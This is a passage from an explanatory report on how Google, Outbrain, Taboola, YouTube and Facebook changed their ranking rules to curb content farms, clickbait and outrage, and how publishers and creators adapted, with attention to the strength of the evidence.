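Google did so two months later. On 24 February 2011 it launched an update that came to be known as Panda. Weintraub (2011), in *Google cuts its content farm subsidy*, quotes the announcement by the engineers Matt Cutts and Amit Singhal. The update aimed to lower sites that added little value, copied from others or were "just not very useful", and to raise sites with original research, reporting and analysis. It noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. (That figure is a share of searches. It doesn't reveal how many sites Google demoted.)

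The engineers had no ready definition of a bad site, so they asked people to judge pages. Search Engine Watch's *Search Engines Are Winning the War on Content Farms* quotes a Wired interview in which Singhal and Cutts said they sent pages to outside raters with a list of questions. The raters were asked whether they would give the site their credit card number, whether they would give their children medicine it prescribed, whether the page could appear in a magazine, and whether it had too many advertisements. The engineers used the answers to work out a definition of low quality that they could apply to the rest of the web.

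Like length in the recipe search, this definition stood in for people's judgement, and producers could study it. It was presumably harder to game, because a site had to look trustworthy in many ways at once, and some of these, such as carrying fewer advertisements, cost money.

Google had one independent check on Panda. It had released a Chrome tool that let users block sites from their search results, and the engineers did not use the resulting data to build Panda. Singhal reported an 84% overlap between the sites users blocked and the sites Panda demoted. This is good evidence that Panda found sites people disliked, but much weaker evidence about how many decent sites it also demoted.

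By late April, according to figures Search Engine Watch collected, Google was sending 80% fewer visitors to Answerbag, Demand Media's question-and-answer site, and traffic to all the company's sites together had fallen 40%. One estimate put the fall in eHow's search visibility at 42%, while the analytics firm Sistrix put it at 66% for April. Demand Media called the Sistrix figure "significantly overstated", according to Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline*. Firms like Sistrix estimate visibility from a site's rankings on a sample of keywords, so neither figure is a count of visitors. Demand Media's revenue for the first quarter still rose 48% on the year before, but only the last five weeks of that quarter came after Panda.

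Richard McCreadie, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, tested whether search results had improved, at the request of New Scientist. He chose 50 queries that content farms often targeted and hired people to judge the results on Google and Bing in March 2011 and again in August. A result counted as low quality if the site was uninformative and seemed to exist mainly to show advertisements. In March, the results for "how to train for a marathon" included sites with generic lists of tips. By August, better pages from publications such as Runner's World had replaced them in the top ten. McCreadie saw similar trends across the 50 queries.

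The study is encouraging, but it can't isolate the effect of Panda. The first test came after Panda's launch, so it missed the initial change, which may have been the largest. Bing's results also improved, though Bing did not use Panda. Microsoft may have made its own changes, or the farms may have cut back. The choice of queries also matters, because a farm that moved on to new subjects would have dropped out of the sample while still appearing in search results.

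Many owners of small sites protested that Panda had penalised them unfairly. Search Engine Watch reported that search industry veterans generally disagreed, because the sites turned out to have thin or duplicated text or too many advertisements. These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, since anyone who inspects a site knowing that Google demoted it will probably find something wrong with it.

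Another complaint was that copied pages outranked the originals. Weintraub mentions an "extraordinary amount of complaining" before Panda about content farms and about scrapers, which are sites that republish other people's articles. Panda aimed to demote scrapers, but demoting whole sites can also make the problem worse. If Google demotes the site that first published an article but not a site that copied it, the copy moves ahead.

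### The helpful content system and the 2024 spam policies

After Panda, a visitor from Google was still worth money, so producers who could no longer run a site like eHow had a reason to find another cheap way to rank. In August 2022 Google launched what it called the helpful content system, which aimed to lower the ranking of sites with a lot of material written more for search engines than for people. With it, Google published the list of warning signs that included writing to a word count. Google's public log of ranking updates shows two more rounds, in December 2022 and September 2023.

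In March 2024 Google merged this system into its main ranking and announced new spam policies. One covers "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Demand Media's 5,700 human-made pieces a day could have violated this policy if Google had decided that they existed mainly to rank.

Another policy covers renting out a site's reputation, known in the search business as "parasite SEO". Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its pages. The lender's pages rank well because the host does, and readers think they are dealing with the host. The how-to site used the same method, but its owner had to build the well-linked site first. Panda and the helpful content system may have made such rentals more attractive. Both assessed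 whole sites, so a cheaply made page would have been safer on a newspaper's site than on a new one.

Google's reviewers enforce this policy by hand, through penalties called manual actions. Google warned in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving penalised pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site would not help, and that it might treat the move as evasion and take broader action. Hiding the pages from search would not automatically lift a penalty either, because the owner still had to write to Google and explain.

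The owners of some independent sites say that Google's helpful content system wrongly demoted them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google's engineers met a group of these owners and acknowledged that the algorithm had unintentionally destroyed good sites. Google offered them no compensation or quick way to recover. The article's tone is openly angry, and it relies on the owners' later accounts, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. Owners can measure how much traffic they lost, but they usually don't know whether the pages that replaced theirs are better.

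A fairly accurate system could still hurt a lot of good sites, because there are so many of them. Suppose Google assesses a million sites, of which 100,000 are farms, and demotes 84% of the farms and 3% of the good sites. It would demote 84,000 farms and 27,000 good sites, so about a quarter of the demoted sites would be good ones. These numbers are invented, and the true error rate could be much higher or lower. To estimate it, a researcher could ask people to compare pages from demoted sites with the pages that replaced them, without saying which was which.

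Such mistakes also affect what producers make next. A farm that loses a site can start another cheaply, while someone who has spent ten years reviewing air purifiers may stop. If so, a correction could also prevent good future work, which its error rate doesn't measure.

### The European inquiry

The complaints about the reputation policy came from larger publishers. Many newspapers earn money from sponsored sections, product reviews with paid links and other commercial partnerships. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a single manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight. RTÉ reports that ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission in April 2025.

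On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). The Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried material from commercial partners (EUbusiness, 2025, *Brussels opens probe into Google 'demoting' some publishers in search results*). The legal basis is the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. According to Tech Policy Press, the relevant articles require Google to treat businesses fairly and without discrimination, both in access to its search engine and in ranking. Google called the inquiry misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found its demotion policy reasonable.

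Both sides have a reasonable argument because they are thinking of different kinds of pages. A newspaper's reputation is some evidence that a partner's product reviews are good if the newspaper chooses and edits them, but it is no evidence of quality if the newspaper rents a folder on its site to a payday lender and never looks at it. The two arrangements can look much the same from outside.

Google offered changes in the spring of 2026, according to a Commission document reported in Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, announced that from 30 August these manual actions would no longer affect results for searches made from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so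 that over time it ranks on its own. The penalties continue outside the European Economic Area.

Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, distinguishes demotion, which pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, from separation, which removes the ranking boost it got from its host. For a folder of discount coupons on a newspaper's site, the two may have much the same result. Separation seems the better remedy in principle, because it corrects the original mistake of treating the host's reputation as evidence about a third party's page, and a good page can still rank well. But Google has said only that it "may" separate a section, and has given no timetable.

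Google says it has adjusted its enforcement. *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (Meijer, 2026), however, quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it. A breach could still bring a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide turnover. The Commission's €890 million in fines against Google in July 2026 concerned other matters. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) attributes €460 million to Google's favouring its own services in search and €430 million to restrictions in its app store.

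### How long did each correction hold?

| Correction | What it targets | Launched | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Sites that add little or copy others | February 2011 | Part of Google's main ranking |
| Helpful content system | Sites with much material written for search engines | August 2022 | Part of the main ranking since March 2024 |
| Scaled content policy | Many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings | March 2024 | In force |
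| Site reputation policy | Outside pages that exploit a host's standing | March 2024 | In force, but without penalties for searches from the European Economic Area |

These dates are a poor guide to how long each correction worked, because a correction can stay in force long after producers have found a way around it. The best evidence of lasting benefit is for Panda, and it covers only the six months or so to August 2011. Google revised Panda five times between 11 April and 12 August, so the evidence is for a rule that changed about once a month. Studies that repeat the same queries over longer periods, which a later section covers, are better suited to showing when bad pages return.

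The gaps between Google's corrections are hard to interpret. More than eleven years passed between Panda and the helpful content system, and then about a year and a half before the policies of 2024. But Google kept changing its ranking throughout the longer gap, often without naming the changes, and generative AI made writing far cheaper during the shorter one. Google's log lists 38 ranking updates of all kinds since the start of 2022. Four of the eight in 2026 were spam updates, compared with one of the four in 2025. This could mean that spammers are adapting faster, that Google is catching more of them, or that Google now makes smaller changes more often.

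The problem has kept coming back. Google finished its latest core update, a broad revision of its main ranking, on 24 November 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete*). Google described it as a "regular update" meant to surface relevant and satisfying content (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Core Update Rolling Out*). Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compared it to Panda, though this is one columnist's reading from only nine days after the update finished. Taylor also advised site owners to check which templated folders and subdomains had lost visibility. Templated pages repeat one layout with the details changed, such as a page for every town, and are another cheap way to cover every common query. Google has already announced another core update for December (Pi Datametrics, *Google Algorithm Updates*).

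Each correction made one cheap way of ranking less profitable, but producers could still profit by finding another. Some now write for AI answer engines instead. Google could also have refused to place advertisements on the farms' pages. That would have reduced what the farms earned from every visitor, including those who arrived from Bing or Facebook, but Google would still have had to decide which sites were farms.

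Regulators curtailed the reputation policy before anyone could show whether producers had adapted to it. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reports that enforcement began in May 2024 in the United States and in late January 2025 for German sites. Penalties against those German sites therefore affected German searchers for about 19 months. A researcher could measure what the penalties achieved by running the same English queries from London and Dublin, because Ireland is in the European Economic Area and Britain is not. If rented pages now rank higher in Dublin, separation is weaker than the penalty it replaced. The comparison would reveal less about the supply of rented pages, because a newspaper deciding whether to rent out a folder counts its readers in both cities.

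## How did article-recommendation widgets fill with clickbait?

News sites often put a box of links below a story, with a title such as "You may like" and a picture and headline for each link. Some links lead to other stories on the same site, and other sites have paid for the rest. The two largest suppliers of these boxes, known as widgets, are Outbrain, founded in 2006, and Taboola, founded in 2007.

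Taboola and Outbrain both began with a benign aim. Taboola's founder, Adam Singolda, wanted to build the reverse of a search engine, which would show people things they didn't know they were looking for (Griffith, 2014, *How Taboola and Outbrain are battling a bad reputation… and each other*). Yaron Galai had already started three advertising companies when he founded Outbrain to help people discover interesting content. In Outbrain's *Sustaining Premium Publishing*, he wrote that one of those companies, Quigo, had taught him how "short-term driven ad models" erode trust and lower the quality of ads. He wrote this in 2016 while defending Outbrain against criticism, but he had told Griffith in 2012 that he wanted to avoid the "highly optimized crap" of banner ads.

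### Buying clicks and reselling attention

The site behind a link usually pays the widget company for each click, and the widget company passes a share to the news publisher. Outbrain's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), a draft prospectus, reports 2020 revenue of $767 million. Outbrain spent about 75% of that, $573 million, on acquiring traffic, which mostly means paying publishers. Publishers whose print advertising was shrinking found this money hard to refuse. *There's a Simple Reason For All Those Taboola and Outbrain Links* (Ingram, 2016) reports that in 2014 the magazine company Time Inc. signed a three-year deal with Outbrain worth an estimated $100 million.

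Many of the sites that bought links wanted visitors only to show them ads, which is profitable as long as a visitor costs less than the ads earn (Marketing Brew, 2022). The advertising industry calls these sites "made for advertising". In an example from Marketing Brew (2021), someone reading a political explainer clicks on a headline about pool noodle hacks. Ordinary brands pay for the ads, though few would deliberately choose to advertise on such pages. The consultancy Ebiquity found that advertisers had spent $115 million on clickbait sites, and that its American clients spent an average of 9.8% of their budgets there.

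Some invented prices show why these sites can outbid good journalism. Suppose three sites want the same slot in a widget:

- A newspaper wants readers for an investigation. The average visitor reads 1.5 pages, and the ads on each page earn 1 cent, so a visitor is worth 1.5 cents.
- A second site has a slideshow of ageing celebrities, with each picture on a new page. The ads earn only half a cent a page, but the average visitor clicks through 12 pages and is worth 6 cents.
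- A third site has what looks like an article about debt but is really a pitch for a credit card. One visitor in 200 signs up, which earns the site $60, so the average visitor is worth 30 cents.

The widget ranks links by the bid per click multiplied by the expected number of clicks, a common rule in auctions of this kind.

| Link | Clicks per 1,000 displays | Highest affordable bid per click | Income from that bid per 1,000 displays |
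|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper investigation | 2 | 1.5 cents | 3 cents |
| Celebrity slideshow | 4 | 6 cents | 24 cents |
| Credit-card pitch | 1 | 30 cents | 30 cents |

The newspaper comes last by a wide margin. If the publisher hosting the widget keeps 75% of the income, it gets at most 2.25 cents from the investigation and 18 cents from the slideshow. The newspaper could outbid both rivals if it earned more from its visitors. For example, if one in 500 took out a subscription worth $100, each visitor would be worth another 20 cents on average. The auction favours whoever makes the most money from a display, which may have little to do with the quality of the page.

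Content farms spent little on writing because each page drew too few visitors to recover the cost. A site that buys a million visitors through widgets can easily afford a $300 article, which costs 0.03 cents per visitor. But better writing earns little extra because people click before they read, so it makes more sense to work on the headline and the picture. In *Recommended For You*, Bashir, Arshad and Wilson (2016) collected about 131,000 ad links from the widgets of five companies and found that they pointed to only 2,689 domains. They concluded that advertisers' main strategy was to flood the widgets with different ads, although some of the links differed only in a tracking code.

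### The purge of November 2012

Outbrain accepted ordinary articles from publishers funded by advertising, and marketers' own material if readers could tell a marketer was behind it. By 2012, a growing number of marketers were building sites that looked like ordinary publishers. In AdExchanger's *Outbrain Updates Content Marketing Algos, Risks Near-Term Revenue*, Galai said the company had seen small signs that something was wrong but couldn't work out what until one of the marketers, "possibly absent-mindedly", explained the scheme to an Outbrain account manager.

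Outbrain cut these buyers off that November. They had brought in 15 to 20% of its revenue, and at times as much as 25%. Publishers received a share of that revenue, so they lost income too. David Sasson, Outbrain's chief operating officer, said in Xconomy's *Outbrain Purges Customers Who Abused Platform, Takes Hit on Revenue* that some of the sites seemed to have original content but were pushing a product or a subscription. The growing volume of submissions had also made it harder for the company to check them.

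AdExchanger compared the purge to Google's Panda update. But Google's engineers had looked for bad sites by asking people to rate pages. Outbrain learned of the scheme only when a customer revealed it, even though the company could see every link and click.

Giving up that much revenue with no plan to replace it is good evidence that Outbrain cared about its readers' trust, but it is not conclusive, because the company also had a commercial motive. Digiday's *Content Marketing's Got a Quality Problem* points out that Outbrain had built its business with the help of such marketers and came to believe they would eventually drive away users and then publishers. Galai's account of the purge also became more flattering over time. In AdExchanger's *Can Outbrain Move Away From Clickbait?*, a 2018 interview, he said Outbrain had "completely blocked" fake news in 2011 or 2012 and given up 25% of its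 revenue to do it.

Marketers kept submitting content, and in August 2013 Outbrain announced that it was rejecting half of it (Outbrain, 2013). In July 2014, according to Griffith, it banned another group of producers, this time targeting ads disguised as stories.

They could also go to a competitor. In May 2013 a Taboola executive told Digiday that he saw no problem with a golf site that required an email address before showing its tips, or with a video selling a guide to six-pack abs. Competition made strict standards expensive. In the example above, a company that refused the slideshow and the credit-card pitch could offer the publisher 2.25 cents per thousand displays, while a rival that accepted them could offer at least 18 cents.

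### Screening links or watching readers

Outbrain tried to stop bad links before readers saw them. Its staff reviewed each submission, an anonymous editorial board checked the content against its guidelines, and the company BillGuard helped it identify merchants associated with unwanted credit-card charges. But reviewers can miss well-disguised links, as they had before the purge, and a site can change a page after they approve it. About a third of the domains that Bashir and colleagues examined always forwarded visitors to another domain, which makes checking harder even when the redirect is legitimate.

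Taboola also vetted ads, but it relied more on publishers and readers. Editors could remove links from their own sites, and from September 2013 readers could click an X to reject a link. Readers can catch things that reviewers miss, but only after the link has appeared. Singolda told Griffith that more than 1.3 million readers had used the X by August 2014, equivalent to about 0.3% of the 400 million people Taboola reached each month.

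Taboola also measured what people did after clicking, and demoted links whose visitors quickly left. This should catch articles that don't deliver what their headlines promise. But the slideshow would still do well, because a visitor who clicks through 12 pages looks more engaged than one who reads a good article and leaves satisfied. Sphere, which Outbrain launched for large publishers in 2018, had no pay-per-click bidding but had a similar weakness. Galai told AdExchanger that Sphere's only evidence of a reader's interest was whether they clicked beyond the first page.

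### What the widgets contained

In 2016 the non-profit group ChangeAdvertising.org found that 41 of the top 50 news sites used article-recommendation widgets, and that more than a quarter of the ads in them led to clickbait sites. Nieman Lab's *Recommended content widgets still have major disclosure and clickbait problems* (2016) adds that the group examined only 312 links, collected over two days. The owners of 89% of the clickbait sites had registered them anonymously, compared with 26% of legitimate advertisers. The group's founder also ran an ad-blocking software company, and so stood to gain from making online advertising look bad.

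The study by Bashir and colleagues is much larger and has no such conflict of interest. They sorted the pages behind the links by topic rather than counting clickbait. Listicles (articles written as lists) made up 18% and credit cards 16%, followed by celebrity gossip at 11% and mortgages at 9%. A page about mortgages isn't necessarily bad, but it isn't the kind of interesting article that Outbrain had set out to recommend.

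In *Bad News*, Zeng, Kohno and Roesner examined ads on news and misinformation sites in January 2020. They labelled 87% of the widget-style ads that loaded as problematic, compared with 17% of banner and other display ads (calculated from their counts; their text gives 20%). "Problematic" covered everything from misleading ads for supplements to celebrity-news content farms that were merely irritating. For Taboola alone the figure was 86%. Only six of Outbrain's 298 ads in the sample could be classified, too few to tell whether its screening was better than Taboola's.

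These figures show that widgets carried worse material than other ads did, but not that widgets caused it to be made, since the owner of a slideshow could also have bought visitors from a social network. There is some evidence that new producers entered the market. Bashir and colleagues found that 40% of advertisers at Revcontent, a smaller competitor, had registered their domains within the previous year. However, some of these may have been existing advertisers who registered new domains after a widget company banned them.

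### Does bad content reflect what audiences want?

Galai blamed the audience's taste. "I cringe when I see Kardashian content," he told Griffith, but he knew it was "the algorithm working as designed". He said that if it were up to him, everyone would see Pulitzer-winning work.

He was partly right, because some people do want to see celebrities. In the example, the slideshow gets twice as many clicks as the investigation and would rank above it even if the widget ignored money. But the credit-card pitch gets the fewest clicks and still wins the slot because it pays the most. Galai himself later told AdExchanger that users hadn't always been getting the best recommendations, partly because of the bidding.

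He also acknowledged in that interview that a click shows "the value of the headline, not the content itself". For example, ChangeAdvertising.org found one link that read "Horrifying Woodstock Photos That Were Classified" but led to a story titled "Rare Photos From Woodstock".

People click on ads of this kind only about once in 500 displays (0.2%), according to a figure cited in *What Makes a "Bad" Ad?* (Zeng, Kohno and Roesner, 2021). A link can therefore succeed while almost everyone who sees it ignores or dislikes it. For the same paper, 1,000 people labelled 500 ads from popular websites and judged many to be clickbait, untrustworthy or distasteful. The ads they disliked included listicles and health supplements. This makes clicks look like a poor guide to what readers in general want, though it doesn't refute Galai, since people sometimes click on things they say they dislike.

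Galai proposed better targeting as the remedy, so that the Kardashian link would appear on a celebrity site and not beside CNN's hard news. By early 2016, more than half the Outbrain and Taboola ads that Bashir and colleagues saw in a test on eight large news sites already depended on the article's topic. Such targeting can spare some readers a link they don't want, but it doesn't improve the page behind the link.

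### Do publishers' revenue targets drive quality down?

In his 2016 defence of the company, Galai blamed the publishers instead. Many set high "goalposts" for how much Outbrain had to earn them each month, he wrote, and this indirectly determined which links appeared. Publishers that cared more about their readers' trust got far fewer paid links.

Publishers had some choice, though one executive told Digiday, "We hate this, but we can't walk away from the money." Slate stopped using the widgets in 2016 because they didn't suit a high-quality site, and Zeng and colleagues found that some sites carried many problematic ads while others didn't.

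That remark comes from Digiday's *In a shift, publishers can no longer count on content-recommendation guarantee checks*, which also shows that the widget companies helped create the pressure. For about three years, Outbrain and Taboola had competed for publishers by guaranteeing them fixed payments. Two publishers said they had received $1 million to $2 million a year. In return, publishers had to deliver a minimum number of page views, which meant putting widgets on nearly every page. The contracts also set the widgets' size and position.

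A guarantee also moves the risk to the widget company, which has to make up the difference if the links earn less than the promised sum. This gives it a strong reason to sell every slot to the highest bidder. Publishers told Digiday that the companies were losing a lot of money this way. So Galai was right that revenue targets push quality down, but Outbrain had agreed to many of those targets to win business.

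Guarantees were becoming less common by about early 2018. Almost a third of Outbrain's top publishers with guarantees had renewed without them over the previous year, and Digiday expected readers to see fewer low-quality ads as a result. Comparing the links on those publishers' sites before and after the guarantees ended would have been a good test of Galai's claim.

### The two companies in 2026

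Outbrain and Taboola agreed to merge in 2019 but abandoned the plan the following year. Both went public in New York in 2021, and Outbrain now trades as Teads. According to *Teads Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Garza, 2026), the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% lower than a year earlier, and it wrote off $272 million of goodwill, the part of its book value not tied to identifiable assets. In the business serving smaller and direct-response advertisers, gross profit before other costs of sales halved to $20 million.

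Its chief executive, David Kostman, said that AI search summaries and algorithm changes were reducing traffic to publishers, some of which had lost 20 to 60% of their page views. He said the direct-response business had suffered more because its feed has to fill every available slot. Having to fill every slot also makes it harder to reject bad links.

Taboola is doing better. *What Taboola.com (TBLA) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Garza, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue fell 7% to $462 million, but its gross profit by the same measure rose 7% to $189 million. Taboola has signed up Fox News, and more than 100 sites use its answer engine, DeeperDive. But people are seeing fewer of its ads per page, possibly because they are scrolling less.

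Taboola also dropped some of the sites that carried its widgets. AllMind's *Q2 2026 Taboola.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) quotes Singolda describing them as "low-quality publishers that were not delivering value for advertisers". The company wrote off $12.2 million that it had paid publishers in advance, according to PPC Land (2026), and ad rates rose. Taboola judged the sites by their value to advertisers, so the clean-up isn't evidence that the links got better for readers.

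Google also forced Taboola to withdraw Explore More, a product that showed people additional sponsored content when they pressed the back button to leave a site. In April 2026, Google announced in *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) that it would ban such techniques from 15 June. It noted that people reported feeling manipulated and becoming less willing to visit unfamiliar sites. Taboola had expected the product to contribute more than $20 million in the second half of the year.

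## What did publishers and creators do when social platforms changed what they rewarded?

YouTube, like the recommendation widgets, rewarded clicks. In 2012 it began to rank videos by how long people watched them. In 2018 Facebook, worried that people were passively watching too much video, began to favour posts that started conversations. Both changes were well intentioned, and publishers and creators adapted to both.

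### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube suggested videos mainly based on how many clicks they got. A thumbnail of a knockout punch could draw plenty of clicks to a video of a man in his living room talking about the fight. YouTube also gave prominent places to video responses to popular videos. To take advantage of this, women known as the "Reply Girls" began posting about five short responses a day with revealing thumbnails in November 2011, according to *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* (Ribes, 2020). Many viewers complained or left early, but their clicks and angry comments still raised the videos' scores.

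YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that time watched would now matter more than clicks. It told creators to keep making engaging videos, whether they lasted a minute or an hour.

Views on YouTube fell by about 20% as soon as it began rewarding watch time in 2012. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the engineering director Cristos Goodrow recalled a creator who phoned to say he had quit his job to make videos and would now have to go back to work. Goodrow said the man's videos were misleading. BW Businessworld, which also interviewed Goodrow, reports that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear. Nobody seems to have published a count, so the evidence that the videos on offer improved is mostly Goodrow's word. His account is believable, though, because a viewer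 who leaves after four seconds adds almost nothing to a video's watch time. Facebook made a similar correction in 2014, demoting articles that people quickly came back from. HeraldNet judged that it had worked but gave no figures.

### Longer videos, and more of them

If extra footage is easy to produce, the easiest way to gain watch time is to make a longer video. Cartoon Brew quotes YouTube guidance comparing a three-minute video that viewers watch in full with a six-minute video of which they watch 55% on average. The longer video comes out ahead, with 3.3 minutes of watch time per viewer against 3, though in the example its viewers also spend longer on the site as a whole. If everyone watches the first half of the longer video, they watch only a tenth of the second half on average. YouTube warned that padding a video doesn't work because viewers leave, but by the guidance's own arithmetic,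 padding still adds watch time if they don't leave too soon.

At first, creators disagreed about what the new rule rewarded. Later in 2012, YouTube reported that some were shortening their videos so viewers would watch a higher percentage of them, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they were mistaken, because it wanted to increase the length of the whole viewing session.

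YouTube creators eventually switched to longer videos. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko said his videos had gone from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. An executive at a video company called 10 to 16 minutes the "sweet spot". Creators also paid more attention to pacing. Fine Brothers Entertainment studied when viewers stopped watching its 11-minute videos, and moved the advertisement from the seventh or eighth minute to the fifth or sixth, when more people were still watching.

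Ko also had a financial reason to make longer videos, since those over ten minutes could carry several ads. He made the change years after YouTube adopted watch time, when it had begun removing ads from some of his videos, so advertising may have mattered more to him than ranking. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) examined the advertising motive by itself, using the ten-minute threshold and a tool for placing ad breaks that YouTube launched in November 2015. The data covered more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million videos. Creators who could add more breaks cut their production of mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and moved towards niche subjects, which made the supply of videos more varied. Kerkhof suggests that ads put viewers off, so a creator who shows more of them has to avoid direct competitors.

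The available measurements of length don't separate the two motives either. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* gives the average time people spent on each video as 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 after the change. Part of the rise came before the change, and YouTube could have caused the rest by recommending different videos, even if creators hadn't changed what they made. YouTube's *Top Trending Videos Almost Over 9.5X Longer Now* reports that the year's ten top trending videos were over 9.5 times longer on average in 2019 than in 2010. But it compares a worldwide list with an American one, and ten hits are little evidence of what most creators made.

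Some creators can't easily produce more minutes of video. The animator Ross O'Donovan, quoted by Cartoon Brew, complained that watch time favoured people who film themselves talking or playing games. Simon's Cat, a successful animation channel, had published about 70 minutes in six years. O'Donovan also belonged to Game Grumps, a live-action channel that produced 30 minutes a day, enough to match that total in under three days. He argued that YouTube had unintentionally made animation harder to sustain.

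Ribes looked for this effect in 3,376 videos that 25 animation channels published between 2006 and 2018. In 2011, three of the channels published 28 videos, an average of about nine each. In 2012, seven channels published 229, an average of nearly 33 each, and the average stayed above 30 afterwards. Ribes links this to a move towards quicker work, such as simpler drawing, tutorials and "machinima", which is animation made with video-game software.

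The rise is large, but it rests on very few channels, and four of the seven were new to the sample in 2012. Ribes also chose the channels from a ranking published in 2019, so the sample would miss any animators who gave up after the change, the people O'Donovan was worried about. Some creators may also have posted more often than they needed to. YouTube now tells them that growth in views is not correlated with the time between uploads.

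Longer videos still seem to earn more. Tubefilter's *Little Dot's new data digs into YouTube viewer habits across video lengths* (2026) reports that in one company's data a two-hour video earned on average 100 times as much as a 20-minute one. The two-hour video is only six times as long, so length alone can't explain the gap, and channels may save their most popular material for long uploads. Creators have also moved toward short videos since 2021, when YouTube introduced and heavily promoted its Shorts format. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) followed about 70,000 channels through 2021 and 2022 and found that they posted Shorts more and more often. The sample included only channels that had posted at least one Short, so it doesn't show how many creators ignored the format.

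### Why YouTube added surveys

People sometimes regret what they watch. In a post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts watch time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have rated what they watched. YouTube checks the predictions against ratings it left out of the training.

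Under this measure, a padded 12-minute video that a viewer finishes and gives three stars counts for nothing, while a good four-minute video counts for four minutes. That should make padding less profitable, but Goodrow reported no evidence on whether creators responded.

Surveys also don't measure whether a video is true. Goodrow pointed out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube also uses human evaluators for news and information. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone.

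### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its News Feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups over what he called "public content like posts from businesses, brands, and media", as Nieman Lab (2018) reported. He cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

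They did spend less time on it, which is evidence that he was sincere. But internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) describe another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and some employees feared that people would eventually leave.

Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions". Its internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

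The table shows how two invented posts by a political party score under these weights, without the multipliers. The last column shows their scores after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, which it had done by October 2020.

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Significant comments | Score in 2018 | Score without angry reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a housing bill | 60 | 0 | 3 | 150 | 150 |
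| Insult to a rival party | 20 | 15 | 25 | 845 | 770 |

The insult easily outscores the explanation because a comment is worth 30 points whether its author is grateful or furious. Nearly all of the insult's points come from comments, so removing the angry reactions lowers its score by only 9%. The insult also takes less work to write.

Facebook told publishers that discussion mattered. *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, a set of notes from a company briefing, records advice to reply personally to comments and build groups around a subject. The presenters also gave examples of engagement bait, meaning posts whose writers beg for likes or comments.

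That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

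BuzzFeed had an interest in getting the rule changed, because its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and concluded that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

### Did political parties become more negative?

In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that the social media team of one party in Poland estimated it had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but that these got the most engagement and "you use what works".

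These people knew why they had changed their posts, which outsiders can only infer. But they also had reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness. The 80% figure is a team's estimate rather than a count.

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, checked the Polish claims against public data for The Washington Post, in an article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. A mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but after that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, which supports the claim that negative posts spread further. But the two largest parties didn't respond as the internal report would suggest. Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, the year it lost power, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018.

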